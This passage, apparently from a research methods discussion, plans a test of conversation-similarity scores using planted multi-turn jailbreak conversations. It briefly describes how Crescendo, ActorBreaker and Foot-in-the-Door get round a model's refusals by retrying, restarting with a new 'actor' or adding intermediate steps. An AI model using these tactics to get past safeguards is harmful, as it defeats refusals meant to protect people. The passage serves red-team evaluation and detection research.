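*MT-JailBench* could supply some of the material, since it splits each attack into interchangeable parts, including one that controls what happens after each reply. Crescendo retries a refused message, ActorBreaker can start again from the first turn with a different "actor" (an entity that is drawn from the harmful request and anchors the conversation), and Foot-in-the-Door can insert an intermediate step. A tester could combine each of these strategies with the same message generator, so that the attacks differ mainly in how they handle refusal.

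The main risk is that the planted paths would be too easy to recognise. If one language model writes every conversation from the same 16 outlines, it may repeat stock phrases for each step, and a method could succeed by detecting those phrases. Using several models and some human writers, with different writers for each anchor and its match, would reduce this risk. Summary-based methods may also have an advantage, because they turn a conversation back into something like its original outline.

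Real attacks are also messier than planned ones, so failing the test would be more informative than passing it. A score that misses a clean reversal in a planned conversation is unlikely to detect a partial one in a real attack. If a score passes, people would still need to check it on real attacks by reading a sample of the pairs it places close together and of those it places far apart.
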